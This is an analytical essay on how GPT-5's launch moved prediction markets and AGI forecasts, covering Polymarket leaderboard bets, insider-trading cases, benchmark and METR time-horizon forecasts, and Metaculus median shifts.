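The market settled for Google because a Google model, almost certainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest unadjusted score on 31 August. Several pieces of evidence suggest GPT-5 was ahead on the page most people saw on launch day.

In late August, Arena announced that its leaderboard for search tools would show scores without style control by default, because style affected those scores differently than in ordinary chat. This implies that the text leaderboard showed style-controlled scores by default. A trader who opened it on 7 August would have had to turn style control off to see the scores that mattered for the bet.

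Raab describes Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader who made $10,000 in a few hours in early August by betting against GPT-5's success. McCoy had noticed that people were misreading a ranking site that appeared to favour the model. Most likely, they saw GPT-5 in first place with style control on and bought OpenAI shares, while McCoy had checked the ranking with it off. This is an inference, because none of these sources gives GPT-5's launch-day scores under the two settings.

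The size of the drop also suggests that traders reacted to a score and not just to a dull presentation. OpenAI's odds went from 3 to 1 in favour (75%) to about 6 to 1 against (14%). To justify that change, the news had to be about 18 times as likely if OpenAI was going to lose the market as if it was going to win. A lukewarm first impression of GPT-5 is hardly that informative about a vote count three weeks later, but a published score that puts Google ahead under the market's exact rule could be.

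### What the swing measured

Marcus cited the drop, along with complaints from disappointed users, as evidence that OpenAI's credibility had fallen dramatically by the end of the night. He was partly right. If the 75% price reflected an expectation that GPT-5 would top the unadjusted ranking, then voters liked the model less than traders had expected. But if part of that price came from people who had misread the leaderboard, that part of the fall only corrected their mistake. Nobody can separate the two effects without a timed record of the trades.

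Traders also doubted OpenAI's chances later in the year. After the launch, PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* reported Polymarket odds of 66% that Google would lead at the end of the year, against 16% for OpenAI and 14% for xAI. So traders didn't expect Google's August lead to disappear within weeks. If the year-end market used the same leaderboard, though, it would have had the same bias towards whatever style voters liked.

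Other comparisons favoured OpenAI. The technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote that week that GPT-5 put OpenAI back at the top of the benchmarks but was not a real step change in capability. Epoch AI's index also ranked GPT-5 first. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another ranking based on users' votes, which adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. That ranking had GPT-5 Chat first on 20 September, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI could therefore have had the best model by several reasonable standards while its Polymarket shares were nearly worthless.

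LMArena's scores also had problems that no setting could remove. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that companies tested models privately on the site without disclosing it and reported scores selectively. It also found that owners of proprietary models had better access to the site's data than open-source developers, which made it easier for them to tune their models to the site's voters.

The 61-point fall in OpenAI's price is no evidence about AGI dates, because the market compared companies with each other. Even a perfect ranking would not show whether AI progress had slowed. If Google had released a far better model on the afternoon of 7 August, OpenAI's price would have collapsed in the same way, although AI had just advanced a lot. If every company had stopped improving its models in July, one of them would still have won the market.

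### Trading on confidential information

OpenAI employees could have known GPT-5's release date before the public did. LMArena tested the model before its release, so some people at OpenAI or LMArena may also have seen its score early. Anyone who knew the date or the score could have profited by trading on Polymarket.

There is some evidence that people traded on confidential information, but not that they moved the price. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee who, according to an internal message, had used confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the report at length, says OpenAI revealed neither the employee's name nor the trades. Wired also described 77 suspicious positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets, including some bets on GPT-5's release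 date.

A single large winning bet from a new account is suspicious, but it doesn't prove insider trading, because a popular market attracts many new accounts and few people look for the ones that lost. A bet at 75 cents that GPT-5 would launch by 10 August should win three times out of four on public information alone. A winning bet on an exact date at long odds would be much harder to explain as luck.

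The pattern appeared again in December 2025, when a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, an average of only about $3,300 each, The Information reported.

The largest known insider-trading case involving a technology company concerned bets on Google's search rankings, not AI releases. On 27 May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission filed a civil complaint. The prosecutors' statement, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. According to Sidley's *Prediction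 Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), he allegedly used Google's own search data to bet on which celebrities would top its "Year in Search" rankings.

Insider trading can make a market's forecasts more accurate because it brings private knowledge into the price. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Polymarket and Kalshi courted people with inside information as a source of "signal". But insider trading can also drive away traders who lose to insiders, which makes the market less useful for questions on which there are no insiders.

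Employers began to tighten their rules after the GPT-5 launch. The Information reported that by December 2025, more companies were making sure their long-standing bans on trading stocks with confidential information also covered prediction markets. In September 2026, Parisi relayed experts' advice that employers write policies and train staff, in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*. Apple set out restrictions for employees and contractors in a November 2026 filing, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

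In *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets*, Washenko (2026) described a new Kalshi rule requiring some customers to disclose where they work, but expected it to be only a minor obstacle for determined cheats. An employee can lie about their job or ask a friend to place the bet. Such rules may still discourage casual leaks. If they do, prices on future release dates will depend more on public hints like those Altman gave before GPT-5.

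## Did forecasts of specific AI capabilities move the same way as the AGI dates?

Forecasts of specific capabilities moved only partly in the same way as the AGI dates. By the end of 2025, AI systems scored about as well on most benchmarks as an optimistic group of forecasters had predicted at the start of the year. Over roughly the same period, Metaculus's strong AGI date moved more than a year and a half later. In the one capability market with several dated readings after GPT-5, traders became more cautious during the autumn, as the AGI forecasters had, but by February 2026 a new model had exceeded the traders' forecasts.

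### What forecasters expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, invited its readers to forecast AI developments that year. Epoch AI analysed the forecasts with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress.

The 421 participants came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the group expected unusually fast AI progress. Three quarters also saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

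They forecast what the best score on each of five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Many also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time, including o3 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
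| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The median forecast was too high only for SWE-bench Verified, by 7 points. It was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too low by 13 points for OSWorld and 20 for Cybench. Some participants had guessed low on Cybench because they thought AI companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

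Some of these results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, and the maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July. The starting score for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the final one came from Epoch AI, whose tests often give lower scores. (Its best figure for o3 was 18.7%.)

Participants did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

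### Three capabilities around the launch

The survey shows what people expected before GPT-5 but not how they reacted to it. Dated forecasts from both sides of the launch are scarce:

| Question | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest median) | — | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score above 85% before 2026 | — | 14% chance (Metaculus, 1 November) | No |
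| Best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest median) | — | 80.9% |
| Gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | — | Already settled | Yes |

GPT-5's launch could not have affected forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each announced a gold-medal score more than two weeks earlier, in July 2025. Each company's model had solved five of the six problems, and OpenAI's was an experimental model, not GPT-5. Without a dated price from before the contest, one can't say how much the result surprised traders.

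The 14% chance for FrontierMath comes from the sidebar of Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025). That was high with two months left, since the best year-end score was less than half of what the question required.

FrontierMath forecasts had moved a great deal in December 2024, when OpenAI reported o3 results that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before that announcement and around 10% above it afterwards.

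GPT-5 fell short of the *AI 2027* scenario on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario had the best score reaching 85% by the end of August, but a commenter in the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on LessWrong noted that the actual figure was 75%. Another commenter looked at METR's stricter measure, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It was 25 minutes for GPT-5, and the commenter could not see how any model would reach the four hours that the scenario's accelerating curve implied for the end of 2025.

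GPT-5 was therefore evidence against the fastest forecasts, but not against the slower trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably good arguments for expecting a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, about three and a half times what GPT-5 reached. But the post estimates that time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024.

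Manifold's *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)* was a bet on whether AI would go from completing most 15-to-60-minute tasks to completing most one-to-four-hour tasks in under a year. It resolved to Yes on 3 September because GPT-5 had passed two hours. Only seven people had traded on it.

### A market on METR's time horizons

Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* opened after the launch and asked for the longest 50% time horizon of any model released by 31 August 2026. Traders chose between six ranges, and each range corresponds to a pace of progress. GPT-5's horizon was 2.28 hours, and there were about 12.8 months between its release and the deadline, so

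doubling time = 12.8 months ÷ log₂(horizon in hours ÷ 2.28).

For example, a horizon of 8 hours is 3.5 times GPT-5's. Reaching it takes 1.8 doublings, or about one every seven months, which is METR's long-run trend. The odds below come from saved copies of the page, and the last row is based on the assumption that probability is spread evenly within each range.

| Longest horizon | Doubling time required | 13 September 2025 | 14 October | 16 December | 7 February 2026 |
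|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | Over 9 months | 18% | 16% | 15% | 4% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 7 to 9 months | 12% | 19% | 27% | 8% |
| 8 to 12 hours | 5.3 to 7 months | 22% | 27% | 27% | 32% |
| 12 to 16 hours | 4.5 to 5.3 months | 17% | 17% | 16% | 36% |
| 16 to 24 hours | 3.7 to 4.5 months | 19% | 13% | 11% | 16% |
| 24 hours or more | Under 3.7 months | 11% | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| **Median** | | **11.5 hours** | **10.3 hours** | **9.2 hours** | **12.7 hours** |

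Between September and December, the median time horizon forecast on Manifold fell by more than two hours, and the chance of 16 hours or more halved from 30% to 15%. The strong AGI date on Metaculus was also moving later that autumn. The Manifold market was small, with 13 traders in the first copy and 26 in the December one, so a few people could have caused the change. They had good reason to lower their forecasts, though, because the longest horizon METR had measured by mid-December, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, was only 18% longer than GPT-5's.

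Expectations may have been higher before GPT-5. An older market asked the same question about models released by February 2026, and a copy saved on 21 July 2025 shows a Manifold user calling 6 to 8 hours "the obvious bet". A year before that deadline, the leading model had a horizon of 59 minutes, so reaching 6 to 8 hours would require a doubling every four to four and a half months. At that pace, the horizon would reach 15 to 23 hours by August 2026, well above the 10 or 11 hours that traders expected in the first months after the launch. This is weak evidence, because it compares one person's remark with a market price.

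### What the traders missed

The autumn forecasts proved too low. On 19 December, three days after the third reading, METR added a result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts that result at about five hours. The model had already been public for more than three weeks, so traders were partly betting on a measurement METR had not finished.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in early February, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That is 2.4 doublings in the six months after GPT-5, or one every two and a half months. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the bottom of that range would mean a doubling about every five months, which is faster than the pace implied by the December median.

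The change was abrupt in Manifold's market *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*. In an undated copy, traders gave 57% to a horizon of 6 to 8 hours and 13% to one of 8 to 16 hours. They gave only 1% to horizons under four hours, so the copy must date from after the Opus 4.5 result. By 8 March, they gave 92% to a horizon of 8 to 16 hours.

Experts made the same mistake. Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, predicted in mid-January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Cotra considered that much too conservative.

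The trend over 2025 as a whole would have been a better guide than the autumn's results. If horizons had kept doubling every 135 days, the rate ryan_greenblatt estimated in August, they would have reached about 17 hours by the deadline. The October median implied that traders expected progress to slow to a doubling every 179 days, close to the 2024 pace, but it sped up.

How the market resolved is unknown, because the last saved copy, Manifold's, is from 7 February and trading was due to run until 31 October. But on 8 May 2026, METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR would have had little reason to add the warning that day unless the model's estimate was near or above 16 hours. If it was, the correct answer was probably one of the two highest ranges, which traders had given a combined 15% in December.

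Traders also had to predict how METR would measure models. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, and its estimates for individual models shifted somewhat (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a statistical mistake in how it had fitted its curves (METR, 2026). In an informal poll posted in the market's comments, METR staff gave only about a 60% chance that a similar question about the end of 2026 could be settled at all.

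Even with a fixed method, the market's ranges are narrower than the possible error in the measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under different treatments of the human completion times. However, a systematic error in those times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rise in horizons is therefore much better established than the number that decided the market. A reported 10 hours, for example, could mean anything from about 4 to 23 hours, which touches five of the market's six ranges.

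### Fast benchmarks and late AGI

In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected human-level machines before 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

But a forecaster can hold one view without the other. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

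In an invented example, Mia and Tom both expect METR's time horizon to double every six months from GPT-5's 2.28 hours. Mia thinks AGI will exist when the horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours. That takes 6.2 doublings, so her date is September 2028. Tom thinks real work is so much messier than METR's tasks that the horizon must be 40 times longer than Mia's threshold. That takes another 5.3 doublings, so his date is May 2031. Suppose Tom then uses GPT-5 at work, finds it less helpful than he expected from its scores, and raises his factor from 40 to 160. His AGI date moves a year later, but his forecast for METR's time horizon does not change.

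Tom's factor of 40 is plausible. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with figures on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's own tests are consistent with this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) presents new results that include tasks requiring judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, but this is much harder to do for judgment.

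Past growth may also be a poor guide to future growth. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. AI systems found tasks that take people 30 minutes hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In 2025 someone could accept every METR result and still expect slower growth, though the results of early 2026 went against that view.

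In 2025, benchmark scores rose about as quickly as optimists had forecast, while the forecast date for strong AGI moved later. The divergence was clearest that winter. The METR market's median rose from 9.2 to 12.7 hours between mid-December and early February, but in late January the strong AGI date was still three months later than in November.

Two facts don't fit this explanation neatly. Traders on the METR market had lowered their forecasts during the autumn, so some of that season's pessimism was about measurable capabilities, not just about what benchmarks mean. AI revenue was also nearly twice the forecast of a group that was already unusually optimistic about AI, when it should have fallen short if AI had been improving on tests without becoming more useful.

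## How much of the shift was due to GPT-5?

GPT-5 probably caused only a small part of the shift. Between 22 February and 30 October 2025, the median date for Metaculus's strong AGI question moved later by 38 months. About eight of those months could be due to eight months passing without AGI, and more than two thirds of the remaining shift had happened by 9 August, two days after the launch. Forecasters who explained their move to later dates mostly cited evidence that had built up since the spring.

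### How far a date moves when nothing happens

A forecast's median date tends to move later as time passes without the event, an effect called calendar drift. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each month until it arrives, and the median date is five years away. If eight months pass without AGI and nobody learns anything else, the median is still five years away, so the date has moved eight months later.

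On that assumption, drift accounts for about 8 of the 38 months between February and October and leaves 30 to explain. With the figures that Wiblin gave for the whole year, the unexplained part is only half as large. The table compares three starting points with the median of November 2033 in late January 2026:

| Starting point | Median then | Months later by January 2026 | Months that had passed | Movement beyond drift |
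|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | 22 | 13 | 9 months |
| Start of 2025 (Wiblin) | July 2031 | 28 | 13 | 15 months |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 43 | 11 | 32 months |

The three starting points fall within two months of each other, but the shift measured from the last is more than three times as large as the shift measured from the first. A measurement from February partly reflects how excited forecasters were that winter.

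Forecasters also expected the monthly chance of AGI to fall over time rather than stay constant. In the February copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the community prediction gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within 19 and a half months, or about 1.5% a month. For the years just after the median, it implied only about 0.7% a month. If eight months pass without AGI, a forecaster with this curve loses probability at the higher rate and makes it up at the lower one, which takes about twice as long. The median therefore moves 17 months later instead of eight, which leaves 21 of the 38 months to explain.

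But people who thought robotics would be the last requirement to be met had probably given almost no probability to AGI arriving in the months before October 2025, so their dates should hardly have drifted. Eight months is a reasonable figure between these extremes.

### What is left for GPT-5

The same subtraction can be done for shorter periods on either side of the launch. All figures are in months.

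| Question and period | Movement of the median | Time passed | Movement beyond drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI, 22 February to 9 August | 27 | 5.5 | 21.5 |
| Strong AGI, 9 August to 30 October | 11 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| Weak AGI, 18 July to 30 October | 5.5 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

If GPT-5 caused all the unexplained movement after 9 August, it added about eight months to the forecast date for strong AGI, plus any change in the first two days after launch. This is a generous estimate, since a lot else happened in the autumn.

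The weak AGI question is the better test of the launch. It has a reading from three weeks before GPT-5 came out, and it doesn't involve a robot, so a new language model should affect it more. Yet its date moved later by only about two months more than the time that had passed. The strong AGI date moved further partly because its probability curve is flatter, so the same loss of probability shifts its median more. But a large loss of faith in language models should have noticeably moved the weak AGI date too.

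### New forecasters and new rules

The community prediction could also have changed because different people were forecasting. About 60 people joined the strong AGI question between 9 August and 30 October. If hardly anyone else revised a forecast in that time, the newcomers' forecasts had about half the weight in the community prediction. The predicted chance of AGI by July 2032 fell from 50% to about 45% over the same weeks. Forecasts of 40% from the newcomers would have been enough to cause that fall without any earlier forecaster changing their mind.

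A famous launch can bring in such people even if they have no strong view of the new model. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site sorts questions by activity, so a question with many new predictions or comments rises to the top of the homepage, where more people see it. GPT-5 could therefore have changed the forecast by drawing attention to the question.

A change in Metaculus's rules is a less likely cause. On 18 June 2025, between the February and August readings, Metaculus announced "important updates" to the way old forecasts lapse, which could have affected the median. But the strong AGI question runs from August 2020 to December 2199, so a forecast on it would last almost 18 years under the one-tenth rule in force in October 2025. Even if some old forecasts disappeared in June, they carried so little weight that the median would barely have moved.

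### Greenblatt's update

The clearest account of one person's change of mind comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 20 August 2025, Greenblatt published probabilities from before and after GPT-5 for the full automation of AI research and development. Unlike Metaculus's strong AGI, this milestone doesn't require a robot or a Turing test. The middle column shows what each probability would have become if the monthly chance were constant and Greenblatt had learned nothing since January.

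| Full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | If only time had passed | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 21% | 15% |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 47% | 45% |

Most of the real change was in the probabilities for early dates. If probability keeps rising after 2033 at the same rate as between 2029 and 2033, the August median falls around September 2033, about eight months later than the January median. Almost eight months had passed, so the median moved about as much as it would have from the passage of time alone.

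Greenblatt concluded that automation within three years was about half as likely as before, because there had been a reasonable case for very fast progress in 2025 and it hadn't happened. At the start of the year, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward when it succeeds, still used little computing power, so companies might have been able to expand it quickly. Larger training runs might also have started to bring gains. By August, companies had tried both, and progress was somewhat faster than the long-run trend but with no very large jumps.

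The calculation behind this starts from GPT-5's time horizon of 25 minutes at an 80% success rate. Greenblatt thought AI might start to speed up its own development substantially once that horizon reached a working month, which takes 8.6 doublings. Greenblatt expected a doubling every 170 days, which would put that point in August 2029, four years after GPT-5's launch. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would take a doubling every 96 days, and Greenblatt gave that only about a 25% chance. After that point, automating all of research engineering would probably take about two more years, and the rest of AI research another three months to a year and a half. Counting from August 2029, these steps would end between late 2031 and early 2033.

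Greenblatt also considered an argument in the other direction. Progress on or above the trend is evidence that the trend will last and that AI did not start to level off soon after GPT-4, which should raise the chance of automation by 2033. Greenblatt accepted this but gave more weight to the lack of a jump.

In the last weeks before the launch, Greenblatt's *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025* (2025) already listed many disappointments. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had fallen somewhat below what fast progress would have implied, and OpenAI had released nothing substantially better than o3 at software engineering in the seven months since announcing it. This largely answers a reader who later asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI may have cared more about making GPT-5 cheap to run than about making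 it impressive.

The same post forecast that GPT-5 would have a 50% time horizon of 2.75 hours, and said that more than six hours would be a sign of very fast progress. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. At the pace Greenblatt had extrapolated, one doubling every four months, the 28-minute shortfall equals about one month of progress. A reply pointed out that METR's figure rises to 2 hours 41 minutes if spurious failures are left out, which is only four minutes short of the forecast. The result removed the remaining chance of a jump to six hours but was not much of a surprise.

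Before the launch, Greenblatt also worried that he had not acted on evidence from earlier in the year, and he planned to reassess two to six weeks after GPT-5 came out. A forecast that moved in late August can therefore reflect what people had learned in the spring. Other forecasters may also have waited until after the launch to reassess, and the timing of their changes is not enough to tell them apart from people who were disappointed by GPT-5 itself.

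### Wiblin's explanation

Wiblin gives a broader explanation of why people in the AI world moved their AGI forecasts to later dates during the second half of 2025. It has three technical parts, all about the reasoning models that had caused the excitement.

The first is that what these models learned in training mostly didn't carry over to messier work, though many people had hoped it would. Companies trained them on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. The models became much better at mathematics but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his own timeline, because it ruled out one route to sudden progress.

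The second is that much of the improvement came from letting models think for longer. Wiblin puts this share at more than two thirds, drawing on public analyses by the philosopher Toby Ord. Going from no thinking time to a minute per question is affordable, but the world doesn't have enough chips for ten minutes and then a hundred in ordinary use. Some AI agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human software engineer. METR's time horizons depended partly on the same extra spending, so someone could accept the 2025 trend and still expect it to slow.

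The third part is the inefficiency of reinforcement learning. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then get feedback only on whether its final answer was right. Ord estimates that this training may be as little as a millionth as efficient in its use of computing power as training a model to predict the next word. Companies gained a lot by expanding it from almost nothing, but they couldn't afford to expand it another thousandfold.

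This explanation does not involve GPT-5. Wiblin mentions the model only when he discusses a separate story, popular among journalists and academics, that GPT-5 was a massive failure and showed progress had more or less stopped. He considers that story completely misguided.

Wiblin is not very confident in his explanation either. AI companies have run into diminishing returns before, first with larger training runs and then with training on human feedback, and each time they found something else to scale up. If they do so again, the limits he describes will not slow overall progress much. He also gave this explanation in January 2026, when he already knew which way the forecasts had moved. But it fits the timing, because people would have discovered these limits gradually over the year rather than on one day in August.

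### Patel, Karpathy and a corrected model

Other arguments for later dates had little to do with GPT-5. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI systems lack "continual learning", because a model stops improving almost at once, whereas a new employee gets much better over the first few months by picking up what works. According to Wiblin, Patel said that models were becoming more impressive as fast as optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as sceptics predicted. Patel published the argument in June 2025, two months before the launch, so it could have contributed to the rise on Metaculus by 9 August. Wiblin adds that companies made little visible progress on the problem during the rest of the year.

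On 17 October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on Patel's podcast that AGI was still about a decade away, two years later than the Metaculus median that month. The weak AGI date moved 20 days later in the last five days of October, but that was more than a week after the interview. There are no readings between 31 August and late October, so we can't tell from these values whether Karpathy moved the forecast.

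Some forecasters also moved because they found a mistake in their own work. *AI 2027* had underestimated how much harder it becomes to find improvements as a field advances. The correction did not depend on any AI model being disappointing, and Wiblin reports that it added one to two years to the forecast dates.

### The reasons other forecasters gave

In a reply to ryan_greenblatt, one commenter wrote that GPT-5 had lengthened many people's timelines because it was an incremental step. But the commenter's own timeline had become shorter, because a weak OpenAI would tempt more competitors and investors to enter the race. Another commenter cited GPT-5's strong results in hacking and became more hopeful that language models could lead to AGI.

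On Manifold, traders bet on whether new models had lengthened the AGI timeline of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. To resolve "yes", the market *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?* (2025) required a clear statement from Kokotajlo that models released after 3 April had pushed back his date. ("SOTA" means state of the art.) It stood at 90% in December, though traders had bet only 578 mana on it. Their best evidence was a reply from Kokotajlo about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in which he said the group's timelines were now "a bit longer still" but did not explain why.

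A commenter on the market recalled that Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, months before GPT-5. Kokotajlo reportedly called the GPT-4.5 release a significant influence but not the direct cause, and had trouble estimating how much it had contributed. Since even a professional forecaster had trouble explaining his own one-year change, outsiders are unlikely to be able to work out how much GPT-5 moved a crowd of 1,800.

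Metaculus users rarely gave reasons for their forecasts. They can list and vote on "key factors" for each question. On 30 October, the most popular factor on the weak AGI question by Anthony was a war over Taiwan, with 27 votes. A joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna had 22. None of the five factors shown mentioned GPT-5. On the strong AGI question, the median moved seven months earlier between the copies in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* (26 February 2026) and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* (15 March), while the number of comments stayed at 650.

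### Learning from GPT-5 or reacting to headlines

People can move a forecast because they learned something from GPT-5 or because they read that it had flopped. These explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Justified update on GPT-5 | Reaction to headlines | What the readings show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A step once test results are public, and no steady rise beforehand | A jump in the days of heaviest coverage | Most of the rise came before 9 August, and the weak AGI date was flat until 31 August |
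| Size | In proportion to the surprise, and larger for questions about language models | Large on any question with "AGI" in its title | About 8 months beyond drift for strong AGI, 2 for weak AGI |
| Reversal | Only when new evidence arrives | Fades within weeks, without new evidence | The strong AGI date kept moving later until January 2026, then came forward |

The readings don't fit either column well. The median on the weak AGI question hardly moved in August, although a headline reaction should have been easiest to see on that question and in that month, when complaints about GPT-5 were loudest. The forecast also didn't recover in the autumn, after the coverage had died down. It turned in February and March 2026, when new models had just given forecasters a reason to revise it. OpenAI's price on Polymarket fell sharply on launch day, which shows that traders can react within an hour,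 but the AGI dates show no sign of a similar reaction.

A justified update on GPT-5 alone explains the shift only slightly better. The model fell about a month short of a careful forecast, which isn't enough to justify moving AGI forecasts eight months later, and it had almost nothing to do with robots. The pattern looks more like a slow response to a year of evidence, in which GPT-5 was one item and prompted some people to make a revision that was already overdue.

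That slow response could still have been an overreaction. A mathematical check uses the probability *p*, in percent, that a forecaster gives to AGI arriving by a fixed date. The forecaster's uncertainty is measured by *p* × (100 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If the forecaster weighs evidence correctly, the squared changes in *p* should on average add up to the fall in that uncertainty. A forecaster who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is reacting to noise.

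On the strong AGI question, the probability of AGI by April 2030 was roughly 40% in December 2024, 50% in February 2025, 38% in August and 33% at the end of October. The changes are 10, 12 and 5 points, and their squares add up to 269. Uncertainty fell from 40 × 60 = 2,400 to 33 × 67 = 2,211, a drop of 189. The forecast therefore moved somewhat more than it should have, which would happen if people became overexcited in the winter and then corrected themselves. But the two figures should match only on average, and a gap this large could easily arise by chance in one series of four readings. The readings also leave out any swings between them, which would add to the 269.

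### The data that would settle it

The most useful missing number is the strong AGI median on the morning of 7 August. If it was already June 2032, the launch weekend added at most about a month. If it was the middle of 2031, GPT-5 could have added a year in two days, and the case made here for a small effect would be wrong. Metaculus's records should contain the number. Its API provides the community prediction under the label "recency_weighted". The AGI Timelines Dashboard also lets visitors download its underlying data, according to Longterm Wiki.

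Daily values from June to October would show whether the median rose steadily through the summer or jumped, and whether it moved again after Karpathy's interview. Hourly values would help for launch week, because people needed time to try the model. A jump within the first hour would suggest a response to the presentation or the headlines, while a rise over the following week could also reflect users' experience and METR's result.

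Even a complete record of the median couldn't show whether it moved because newcomers joined or because existing forecasters changed their minds. That would take the individual forecasts, each with a timestamp and an anonymous user ID. An analyst could take everyone who forecast in both July and September, weight them equally, and measure how far their dates moved beyond drift. Comparing them with people who first forecast after 7 August would show how much of the change came from newcomers. Comparing forecasters who revised only the strong AGI question with those who also revised the weak one would help show whether people were thinking about language models or just about the word "AGI".

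## Did events in 2026 bear out the longer forecasts?

Events in 2026 mostly went against the longer forecasts. AI agents became useful to programmers at the end of 2025, while Metaculus's strong AGI date was still moving later. By the second half of 2026, that date was three years earlier than in January and close to where it had been in February 2025. Most forecasters outside the platforms also moved their dates earlier. But nobody can yet say which date was right, and the reversal on Metaculus doesn't necessarily mean the forecast had moved too much.

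### The Metaculus dates in 2026

There are no readings from November or December 2026.

| Date of reading | Strong AGI, 25% date | Strong AGI, median | Strong AGI, 75% date | Weak AGI, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January 2026 | — | November 2033 | — | — |
| 26 February | — | April 2033 | — | — |
| 15 March | — | September 2032 | — | — |
| April | — | June 2032 | — | — |
| 20 June | 20 March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 | 23 June 2028 |
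| 26 July or 26 October | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 | 3 September 2027 |

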